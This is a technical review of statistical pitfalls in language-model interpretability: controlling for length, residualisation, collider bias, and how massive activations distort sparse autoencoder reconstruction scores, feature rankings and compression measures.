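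Ranks handle this case because the counts rise in the same order as the lengths. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether pairs of models that generate text in different ways share fewer wrong answers, controlling for the models' accuracy, and the estimate depended on how they controlled for it. The average association was −0.077 with accuracy entered linearly, and the 95% interval included zero. It was −0.140 with squared and product terms added, and −0.148 with ranks. The relation with accuracy was curved, and the squared and product terms explained about 30% of the variation in the ranked outcome that remained after the linear fit.

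In a rank-based analysis, the values have to be ranked before the control is regressed out. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) dropped an earlier analysis that residualised the raw values and then ranked the residuals, which gives a different answer when the relation is curved. Tieman and Markou warn that even ranking first can leave behind confounding that is additive in the raw values. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* (2024) proposes ranking each item only among those with the same value of the control. For feature counts, that would mean ranking each question against others of equal length.

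Another mistake is to residualise the measurement and then compare the groups. Suppose each token adds 2 to a measurement and being hard adds 10. Hard questions are 30 tokens longer on average, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. A regression on length alone gives a slope of about 2.23, because the slope includes part of the effect of difficulty. The gap between the groups' mean residuals is then 3.1 instead of 10. A single regression on both length and difficulty recovers the full effect of 10.

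*On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found the two-step procedure in 8% of the *Journal of Animal Ecology*'s 1999 papers. *On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables* (2022) warns accounting researchers that the procedure biases both coefficients and standard errors. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses the one-step form on SAE features. One regression compares the effects of editing selected and random features, controlling for edit size, the number of tokens edited, activation frequency and token position.

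Researchers can also regress length out of every coordinate of the activations before training a probe, as *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does. This removes only the linear effect of length. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) still found strong effects of sex and head size in brain scans after regressing them out.

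Correcting a finished probe's predictions is even less reliable. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove that a network trained without the confounder picks up whatever it can infer about the confounder from the input. They also prove that subtracting the part of the network's predictions that is predictable from the confounder generally leaves some of this bias. For example, if a difficulty probe scores a 25-token question as if it had 30 tokens, a correction based on the true length doesn't remove the error. They instead include the confounder as a separate input when fitting the final layer.

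### Partial correlation

Partial correlation avoids the two-step mistake by residualising both variables. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to linearly regress each variable on the controls and then correlate the two sets of residuals.

In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) used residualising to test a confidence score for short factual answers. The score is high when the model puts most of its probability on one candidate for the first meaningful token of the answer. Scores fell as answers got longer, so the score might have been tracking length. But wrong answers also tend to be longer and score lower, so Gabriel and Wang removed the linear effect of correctness from both the score and answer length.

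On two sets of factual questions, controlling for correctness weakened the correlation between confidence and length for Llama-3.1-8B, from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA. Correctness therefore accounts for nearly all of the association on PopQA but little of it on TriviaQA. Some of the remaining association could be due to correctness being a crude measure of the model's knowledge.

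This analysis controls for correctness, so it doesn't directly show whether confidence predicts correctness among answers of equal length. Confidence probably does, because the raw correlations are small. If confidence and correctness correlated at 0.6 on PopQA, for example, the two reported figures for Llama would imply a correlation of about −0.24 between length and correctness, and controlling for length would lower the 0.6 only to 0.59.

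### Dividing by length or norm

Division assumes that the measurement is proportional to the divisor. Suppose every prompt contains a fixed template that produces 30 feature activations, and each token of the question adds 10 more. A 10-token question gives 130 activations, or 13 per token. A 40-token question gives 430, or 10.75 per token. The longer question has 17% fewer activations per token, even though each question token adds 10 in both cases. Regressing activations on question length with an intercept would remove this difference.

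Norm can cause the same problem. An SAE that rescales its inputs to norm 1 gives a feature the same value, say 0.3, whether the original activation had norm 50 or 100. Dividing that value by the original norm gives 0.006 and 0.003, which introduces a twofold difference. The choice of divisor can also reverse a result. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), a study of a brain-signal model, the ratio between the effects of two interventions was 1.32 when the effects were divided by one measure of the interventions' size and 0.28 when they were divided by another.

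Adding text to one condition dilutes a feature's mean activation over tokens if the feature is inactive on the added tokens. In the conspiracy task of Mai and colleagues, the mean activation of features for analysis and causal reasoning rose in all three models after the researchers added the reminder. Dilution can't explain this rise. The mean activation of features for scenario details fell, which dilution alone could produce, so the drop in their summed activation is better evidence that they became less active.

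### When the control removes the effect

When length is a mediator, matching on it removes part of the real effect. The algorithmic tasks in *SPARK* are close to this case. Many of these tasks involve graphs, and a larger graph makes the problem harder and takes more tokens to write out. A length-corrected score still shows whether a prompt gets a stronger response than others of its length, but not how much the response changes with difficulty overall, because the fitted slope already accounts for some of that change.

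The risk of removing a real effect is greater when the control variable is measured on the model's own output. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares the language symptoms that follow damage to MLPs and to attention. The difference between the two symptom profiles was 4.09 percentage points after controlling for word count, 2.52 after adding vocabulary diversity, and 2.10 after adding repetition. The drop could mean either that surface features had inflated the difference or that the controls removed real symptoms, since damage to a model can itself cause repetition and a poor vocabulary.

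In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), residualising the measures on the logarithm of output length removed most of the correlation among them. If hidden reasoning changes how much a model writes, residualising also removed some of the signal.

### When the groups barely overlap

With the question lengths assumed earlier (averages of 10 and 40 tokens, standard deviation 10), the two distributions overlap by only about 13%. Close matching could keep about 27 pairs from 200 questions in each set, mostly around 25 tokens long. These would be unusually long easy questions and unusually short hard ones, so the result might not hold for typical questions of either kind. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same loss when researchers match men and women on strength, which discards much of the data at both extremes.

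Regression keeps all 400 questions but has to extrapolate from much shorter easy questions to estimate how a 40-token one would behave. Stuart cites several studies in which linear adjustment increased the bias when the groups were far apart and the true relation was even moderately curved. If every hard question were longer than every easy one, no adjustment could separate length from difficulty without assuming the shape of that relation.

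### When the control creates a difference

A collider is a variable that two others affect. Controlling for it, or selecting inputs by it, can make its two causes correlate even if they were unrelated. Interpretability researchers risk this whenever they keep only the questions a model answered correctly.

In a hypothetical experiment, half of 200 easy questions and half of 200 hard questions produce a strong internal response. The model correctly answers all the easy questions, but only the hard ones that produce a strong response. If a researcher keeps only the correctly answered questions, 100 of 200 easy questions have a strong response, compared with 100 of 100 hard ones. The researcher would report that hard questions produce strong responses twice as often, although the rate was 50% in both sets before the selection.

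Adding every available control is therefore unsafe. *Prespecification of Structure for Optimizing Data Collection and Research Transparency* (2022) uses the effect of class size on maths scores as an example. Class size and unmeasured ability both affect language scores, which might seem a sensible control. Comparing pupils with equal language scores creates an association between class size and ability, and ability also affects maths scores.

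### Choosing controls from a diagram

Correlations among the variables can't show which of them to control for. *Causation, not collinearity*, a paper on the evolution of brain size, argues that neglecting the causal structure behind the variables is a main source of bias in regressions on that subject. Before choosing controls, the researcher has to state this structure by drawing an arrow from each assumed cause to its effect. The table does this for a study of the total effect of difficulty on a feature count.

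| Variable | Assumed arrows | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Length, if raters labelled long questions hard | length → label; length → count | Control |
| Length, if extra reasoning steps make questions longer | difficulty → length → count | Leave alone |
| Token frequency, if topic sets vocabulary and difficulty | topic → difficulty; topic → frequency → count | Control |
| Activation norm | difficulty → norm → count | Leave alone |
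| Correctness of the answer | difficulty → correctness ← internal response | Don't select on it |

To test whether difficulty changes the count by some route other than norm, a researcher should control for norm. If token frequency affects both norm and the count, the researcher should also control for frequency, because norm is then a collider between difficulty and frequency.

The causal diagram is an assumption, and the data often can't show whether it is correct. Length may partly cause the raters' labels and partly result from the reasoning steps. In that case, a researcher can report the estimate with and without the length control and say which arrows each estimate assumes. Writing new questions that vary length and difficulty separately would avoid having to choose whether to control for length.

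## A few very large activations and the totals they dominate

Even after a researcher matches two sets of questions on length, a measurement can depend mostly on one token in each question. Many measurements sum squared values over tokens, and in many language models a few tokens have far larger activations than the rest. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 3,000 along some direction and the others have 0, while every token also varies by about 50 in the remaining directions combined. The variance is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100 along the first direction and 50² = 2,500 in all the others together, so 1% of the tokens cause 97% of the variance to lie along a single direction.

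The first principal component (PC1) of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. When PC1 accounts for nearly all the variance, a score that averages over directions in proportion to their variance is almost unaffected by the other directions, which may contain most of what distinguishes one text from another.

### Why models produce such large values

Earlier research, summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that massive activations occupy a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them to a single layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalisation step before the MLP enlarges the first token much more than the others and the MLP then amplifies it further. The token's largest values grow several hundredfold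 in this layer. The residual stream then carries forward the resulting vector, whose size and direction hardly depend on the text. The mechanism may vary between models, since *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an assumption behind some earlier explanations holds for only a few models.

The large values affect attention. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, and these must add up to one, even when none of the tokens has useful information for the head. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) explains that a token with a massive activation gets a high score from any other token. It therefore receives nearly all the weight, and researchers call it an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that normalisation turns these tokens into nearly constant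 vectors, which makes the sinks possible.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) disputes the common view that a head attending to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is in effect switched off. It found that the sink's contribution points against those of meaningful tokens, and argues that the sink suppresses noise from weak attention. Massive activations are also not the only way a sink can form. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes an experiment in which a change to training suppressed massive activations but the sinks persisted.

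### A high score can hide a poor reconstruction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how these activations affect SAEs in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They collected activations from the middle layer of each model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained TopK SAEs that keep 64 features per token. For most models they trained five SAEs with different random seeds. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

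The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. The share it misses is the sum of its squared errors divided by the sum of the activations' squared distances from their mean. Any error vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the two parts add up. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, then

total share missed = w₁ × (share missed along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (share missed outside PC1)

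The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

share missed outside PC1 ≈ total share missed × 1/(1 − w₁)

The table gives six of the models, on text that the SAEs had not seen in training.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance missed | Variance missed outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
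| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss a third of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). Judged by total variance explained, they look 180 times as accurate as the Gemma-2-9B SAEs, but they are less accurate outside PC1. Comparing variance explained between models therefore mostly measures how dominant PC1 is in each.

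The same problem affects comparisons between inputs of different lengths, because the first token makes up a larger share of a short input. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for Pythia-160M on contexts of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. The total variance missed rose from 2.4% to 6.3% to 11.9%, so the SAE appeared to get five times worse. But the variance missed outside PC1 fell slightly, from 19.4% to 18.9% to 17.8%, while PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%. Unlike the shorter contexts, the longest ones contained several texts joined by separators, but excluding the separators from the evaluation changed the results very little.

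The effect could be about as large for the 10-token easy questions and 40-token hard ones in the earlier example. Suppose that each question's first token has a value of 3,000 along PC1, everything else varies by 50, and the SAE misses 20% of the variance outside PC1 in both sets. The SAE then misses 0.06% of the total variance for the easy questions and 0.23% for the hard ones. A researcher could report that the SAE represents hard questions nearly four times less accurately, even though it represents the ordinary tokens equally well in both sets.

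### The most important features fail to recur

Researchers often rank SAE features by importance to choose which to study or include in a circuit. Delisle and Tan measured importance by setting one feature at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passing the result to the rest of the model, and recording how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then checked whether SAEs trained from other seeds also contained the 50 most important features. They counted a feature as found if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

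In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 that would be expected among 50 features picked at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models gave similar results. The failure is confined to the top of the ranking, which is the part researchers use. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% recurred, compared with 47% for the whole dictionary.

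An SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally accurate ways, which explains the failure. Suppose an activation is (10, 0), where the first coordinate is PC1. One feature pointing along (1, 0) with a value of 10 reproduces it exactly. So do two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of about 8.3, because their second coordinates cancel. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the cancelling parts can point in any direction perpendicular to PC1, so there are infinitely many such pairs. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, and with 64 available, that limit doesn't favor one solution over another, so each seed settles on a different one.

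The cancellation also makes these features look more important than they are. Removing one of the two features above leaves (5, −6.7) or (5, 6.7), which halves the PC1 value and adds an error of 6.7 in a direction where the original activation was zero. The error grows as the features become less aligned with PC1. If each has a cosine of only 0.1 with it, removing one produces a squared error of 2,500, compared with 100 for removing both. Deleting a single feature may therefore have a large effect only because nothing cancels its partner anymore.

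Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. This left the PC1 value intact, but in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models it caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. In Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 71%, so the cancellation explains less there. Delisle and Tan call the features that jointly rebuild PC1 "tiles". Each SAE has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the active dictionary. At most 2.6% of tiles recur in another run, while the few features that point almost exactly along PC1 recur every time.

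Comparing layers of the same model provides another check. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains 93% of the variance at layer 12, where 8% of the top 50 features recur. At the final layer, PC1 explains 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur.

The result depends on how a researcher deletes a feature. Zeroing a feature that is normally active on the first token produces a state the model never encounters, so Delisle and Tan also replaced each active value with another active value of the same feature. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then recurred, about as many as after their main repair. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did. The figure of 47 out of 50 is therefore partly a product of zeroing in GPT-2, but in Pythia-1.4B most of the instability remains when active values are replaced instead of zeroed.

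The two Gemma models are exceptions. PC1 is least dominant in them, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 features recur, compared with 58% for their dictionaries as a whole. Llama-3.1-8B falls in between, at 40%, although its PC1 is as dominant as GPT-2's. Its tiles are active almost only on the begin-of-text marker, and they account for a smaller share of the total importance. The Gemma exception depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by activation times gradient, the quantity behind many attribution methods, only 46% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-2B, 16% in Gemma-2-9B and none in Qwen-2.5-7B. A study that assigns attribution mass to individual SAE features could therefore have this problem even in a model that passes the zeroing test.

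Large-norm tokens can also affect feature counts. On these tokens in GPT-2, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active features have some alignment with the first principal component (PC1), compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens. In a count of distinct features, the first token, which has a large norm, therefore adds about 60 features to every input's list. These features make up a larger share of the list for a short input than for a long one.

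### Repairs that change the SAE

The main repair, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back to the SAE's output. Adding it back is essential, since the next-token loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.6 to 8.4 when they fixed the PC1 value at its average.

A model can depend on the value of a very large activation even when that value carries little information about the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the value with its average at the same token position left the loss unchanged at 2.60, while replacing it with a single average over all positions raised the loss to 4.61.

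With bypass, the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the most affected models. Unexplained variance outside PC1 also fell, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1–5% in the other models. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 value. That extra number accounts for little of the gain in Qwen, but for a fifth to a third of it in three other models. Across the whole dictionary, the share of features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the top-ranked features are unstable, but not most of the general instability of SAEs.

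An easier fix is to leave the SAE unchanged and drop features from the ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes 0.7–4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur. It is the obvious choice for an SAE that somebody else has already trained, but it cannot fix the reconstruction score because it doesn't change the reconstruction.

Penalising large feature values during training works for a different reason. In the example above, the single aligned feature needs a value of 10, while the two partly aligned features need values totalling 16.7, so the penalty favours the aligned solution. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or accuracy. ReLU SAEs already include such a penalty, and between 95% and 100% of their top 50 features recurred in every model tested. But features partly aligned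 with PC1 still made up 73% of GPT-2's top 50 after the penalty, and their number had grown from 65 to about 1,300. The penalty therefore makes the important features reproducible without making them informative about the text, which a researcher would miss by checking only whether a ranking replicates across seeds.

Better rankings also helped change the behaviour of three models. Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the PC1-aligned features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 65% of cases with either ranking.

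### Dropping tokens

Many researchers leave out the first token. The table shows the share of variance PC1 explains when Delisle and Tan recompute it on the remaining tokens, in contexts of up to 128 tokens. Special tokens are control symbols such as the begin-of-text marker.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
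| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no begin-of-text marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position is enough for GPT-2, and for Llama-3.1-8B in its default setting. In GPT-2, it also fixed most of the importance ranking without retraining. When the researchers excluded the first position from the loss used for ranking, the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 5.5% to 70%.

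In Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B, dropping the first position changes very little, because other tokens have massive activations too. Large-norm tokens make up 1.4% of the text in GPT-2, which is roughly the share of first positions in texts of this length. They make up 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so some must occur later in the text. The two rows for Llama show that the outcome can also depend on whether the tokeniser adds a begin-of-text marker, which papers may not mention. Without the marker, other tokens apparently take over its role. In Gemma-2-2B, the large drop came only when special tokens were removed, which suggests that the marker wasn't always in the first position of the stored array, so it is safer to identify it by its token ID than by its index.

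A norm filter can remove extreme tokens without identifying them in advance. Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded activations with extreme norms during training but didn't publish the cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on its SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, each cut-off removed the same 0.8% of tokens, and the ratio between the variance missed outside PC1 and the total missed fell from 92–220 to about 1.03. The highest cut-off failed at layer 30, where it removed no tokens and left the ratio at 4.0, while the two lower ones reduced it to 1.09.

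Filtering also has to be consistent between training and evaluation. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE on filtered activations and then applied it to all tokens. Its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, much worse than if it had always output the mean. On the ordinary tokens alone, it was as accurate as a standard SAE.

The mean also needs to be recomputed after filtering. In the example at the start of this section, the extreme tokens pull the average along PC1 from 0 to 30. If a researcher filters out those tokens but keeps the old mean, every remaining token is 30 away from it along PC1. That offset accounts for 900 of the 3,400 units of average squared distance, or 26%, although the remaining tokens don't vary along PC1.

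### How far the problem extends

The median ratio of the variance missed outside PC1 to the total missed varies widely among public SAEs. It is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, 1.5 for an SAE for Pythia-160M, and 1.02–1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Qwen Scope it is 98.8 without a norm filter, but that figure includes activations the SAEs' designers had excluded. Medians can also hide differences between layers. In the original Gemma Scope, the ratio reaches 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B.

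Preprocessing explains much of this. OpenAI's SAEs, from Gao and colleagues, rescale each activation to norm 1, so a massive activation counts no more than any other. For one of these SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 when Delisle and Tan measure the error on the rescaled activations and 10.9 when they convert everything back to the original scale. Published reconstruction scores for the best-known SAEs are therefore mostly sound if they refer to normalised or filtered activations. The extreme ratios come from researchers' own SAEs, trained on raw activations with every token included.

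Probes for sentiment and topic hardly depend on PC1. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 SAE features, averaged over up to 64 tokens, to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. Bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, and individual results changed by −2.4 to +3.1 points. Removing PC1 changed the accuracy of probes on the full activations by no more than 0.2 points. A published comparison of probe accuracy on such tasks is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of massive activations, though norm differences among ordinary tokens could still affect it.

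Removing PC1 does not consistently improve interpretability. In a test of automatic feature descriptions, one language model described each top feature from examples, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. After bypass, these predictions improved in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three Pythia models tested, but got worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Compression in the middle layers

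Massive activations also account for the compression valley, an earlier finding that a model's representation of a text appears to shrink to very few dimensions in the middle layers and expand again near the end. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one token with a very large activation is enough to produce this pattern.

The measure starts from a table in which each row is one token's activation. A standard decomposition finds perpendicular directions one at a time, each accounting for as much of the table's remaining squared size as possible, and gives each direction's share of the total. The entropy of these shares is high when many directions have sizable shares and close to zero when one direction has nearly all of the total. Unlike the variance calculations above, this measure doesn't subtract the mean first.

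The proof takes one step. The top direction holds at least as much as any other direction a researcher might choose, including the direction of the first token. Let M be the first token's squared norm, R the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

share of the top direction ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

If the first of 100 tokens has norm 3,000 and the other 99 have norm 50, M is 9,000,000 and R is 247,500. Even if the 99 ordinary tokens all point in perpendicular directions, so that α is zero, the top direction holds 97.3% of the total and the entropy is about 0.36 bits. Without the first token's row, the entropy is 6.6 bits, the maximum for 99 tokens. The same ordinary tokens look almost completely compressed or not compressed at all, depending on whether the first token is included.

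Sequence length also affects the entropy, because R grows with every token and M doesn't. Under the same assumptions, a 10-token question has an entropy of 0.03 bits and a 40-token question has 0.14 bits. If the hard questions were the longer ones, their representations would seem four times as rich only because of their length.

In six models reading maths word problems, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy drops when the first token's norm jumps. Layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in that norm had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the limit they derived from the norms nearly equals the measured entropy, so the norms explain nearly all of it.

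They also deleted the first MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The massive activation didn't form, the attention sinks vanished, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to the usual 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations form in stages, and the compression disappeared only when they blocked all of them.

The gap in activation size between the first token and the rest matters however the model produces it. In Gemma 7B, the first token's activations are large from the start, and the model creates the gap by shrinking those of the other tokens.

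Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as a stage in which the model discards redundant detail. They note that simple classifiers trained on hidden states work best at 25–75% of the model's depth, where the entropy is low. Both observations can be true, but the entropy can't support the interpretation, because by their theorem it would be low even if the ordinary tokens were as varied as possible. The intervention doesn't settle the question either, because removing the sinks also changes how the model processes every other token. A direct test would recompute the entropy from an unaltered model with the high-norm rows left out, but they don't report one.

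The PC1 shares in the table of dropped tokens are the nearest substitute, although they come from a different calculation and mostly from different models. Without the first position, no direction accounts for more than 4% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, or more than 3% in Llama-3.1-8B's, so the apparent collapse into one dimension disappears. A low PC1 share doesn't rule out milder compression among the ordinary tokens. The shares are uninformative for Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models because they still include the later massive activations.

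*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured, with and without the attention sink, whether the tokens a head attends to most are geometrically separate from the rest. The separation was clearly worse with the sink included, especially for groups of 8 to 32 tokens. Excluding that single token removed most of the disruption, but the separation remained imperfect.

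## Norm, position and frequency among ordinary tokens

Tokens without massive activations still differ in norm, position and frequency. Researchers have measured how much each difference changes an SAE's readings, most thoroughly for norm.

### An SAE that scores by direction

Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs whose scores depend less on norm than a standard encoder's do. Their formula is

score = e^b × ‖x‖^a × cos(w, x) + bias

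Here b sets the overall scale and a sets how strongly the norm affects the score. With a = 1 the score is an ordinary inner product, up to a constant, and with a = 0 it depends only on direction. Doubling the norm doubles the first part of the score at a = 1, leaves it unchanged at a = 0, and raises it by about 20% at a = 0.26. The value of a is learned in training, either as one value shared by all features or separately for each feature.

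Removing the norm altogether failed in a short run at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, where an SAE with plain cosine scores explained 0.9% of the variance and 97% of its features never activated. No cosine exceeds 1, so a sum of about 80 features could not match the size of activations with an average norm of about 407.

The main comparison used layer 18 of the same model, 500 million tokens, and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features, an average of 80 active per token. All versions explained 77% of the variance. The shared exponent settled at 0.26, while the separate exponents averaged 0.08, with none above 0.5. Naihin and Stambler conclude that training favors direction over size. But every run started from a = 0, and at layer 27 the average separate exponent was still rising, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. A run started from a = 1 would be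 a fairer test.

The versions differed much more in single-feature probing, which classifies texts using only the feature that best predicts the label. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 0.667 for the standard SAE, 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 with separate ones, and it hardly varied across three training seeds. The table gives results for five of the tasks from one seed. In the "no norm" version, the features' values contain no norm information, and the SAE restores the activation's original norm after decoding.

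| Task | No norm | Separate exponents | Shared exponent | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.644 |
| Programming language | 0.784 | 0.813 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
| News topic | 0.720 | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.705 |
| Product category | 0.675 | 0.715 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.795 | 0.880 | 0.924 | 0.915 |

The gain is large for languages and code and close to zero for product categories. The remaining three tasks, which use short biographies, gain between 12 and 21 points, depending on the task and the version. For sentiment, by contrast, accuracy rises as the score retains more of the norm, from 0.795 with none to 0.924 with the shared exponent, so the norm apparently carries some information about sentiment. The standard SAE does no better than the shared exponent, which suggests that a weak dependence on norm is enough to capture this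 information.

### Features that respond to the largest norms

To see what the standard SAE learned instead, Naihin and Stambler paired features across the two dictionaries if they pointed in similar directions and were active on the same tokens. They matched 8,661 features, leaving 55,789 of the standard SAE's features unmatched. They then sorted tokens into quartiles by norm. The unmatched standard features fired 22 times as much on the top quartile as on the bottom one, compared with 4.7 times for the unmatched cosine features. About 86% of these standard features' activations and 57% of these cosine features' activations fell in the top quartile, compared with the 25% expected if activation didn't depend on norm.

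We can use these shares to estimate roughly how biased a comparison would be. Suppose 35% of the tokens in hard questions are in the top norm quartile instead of 25%, and the features fire at the same rate within each group of tokens as before. The unmatched standard features would then be active about 33% more often, and the unmatched cosine features about 17% more often. A researcher could mistake either increase for an effect of difficulty.

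Whether the result describes ordinary tokens is less clear. The activations on which the unmatched standard features fired had a mean norm of 9,689, which is 48 times the average for all tokens, and Naihin and Stambler don't mention excluding activations with extreme norms. At the same layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that about 0.8% of tokens had extreme norms. If ordinary tokens have a norm of about 98, as Naihin and Stambler's figures for this layer imply, the extreme ones would need a norm of about 13,000 to produce the reported average for all tokens. Roughly three-quarters of the unmatched features' activations would then fall on 0.8% of the tokens. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different texts, but it suggests that massive activations could produce much of the 22-fold ratio. Recomputing the quartiles without the extreme tokens would show whether they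 do.

The standard SAE's squared error in the top quartile is about 185 times the variance there, which is hard to reconcile with the same SAE explaining 77% of the variance overall. Both figures can be true of the same tokens only if the variance within the quartile is below about 0.5% of the overall variance, which is roughly how Naihin and Stambler explain them. But the variance can't be that small if the quartile contains tokens with norms in the thousands, so the two figures probably come from different samples.

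A separate test does isolate variation within a norm quartile. For each feature of a standard SAE, Naihin and Stambler removed that feature's direction from the activations and measured how much the model's output changed. They then checked whether the cosine or the inner product better tracked that change from token to token. The cosine did better for 80–87% of features over all tokens, but for only 40–70% within a single quartile, where chance is 50%. Most of its advantage therefore came from comparing tokens with very different norms.

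### Missing features or noisy values

Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the probing gap to concepts the standard SAE never learned. When they restricted both SAEs to the 8,661 matched features, the gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0.

Another of their experiments suggests that the difference in probing accuracy comes from how the features are scored. They swapped the scoring formulas of a standard SAE and a cosine SAE, both trained on 50 million tokens, without changing the weights. The standard SAE's probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, and the cosine SAE's fell from 0.766 to 0.698. The standard SAE therefore already had directions that could classify the texts about as well as the cosine SAE's. Inner-product values vary with each token's norm, which probably makes any single cut-off less reliable.

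Recomputing a comparison with cosine scores on an existing SAE takes little compute and shows whether the result depends on norm. However, it doesn't produce a better SAE. After the swap to cosine scores, the standard SAE's explained variance fell from 0.709 to 0.599, and the number of active features per token fell from 80 to 55.

Massive activations alone may not explain the probing gap either. Removing the direction they dominate changed Delisle and Tan's probing results by less than a point on average, although those probes combined 20 features and used TopK SAEs. In Naihin and Stambler's experiments, the cosine score also raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802 under TopK, where a token's norm cannot affect how many features it gets.

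Some of the unmatched standard features may still respond to something in the text, even though the label "norm detectors" describes when they fire. A language model described 1,000 features from each SAE and tried to predict from each description where the feature would fire. It succeeded for 20.1% of the standard SAE's features, and for 21.3% and 19.2% of those in the two cosine versions.

### How much the model itself uses the norm

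The case for ignoring the norm rests partly on the swap test described earlier. Exchanging two tokens' directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as exchanging their norms. The ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 across three layers of Qwen3-8B.

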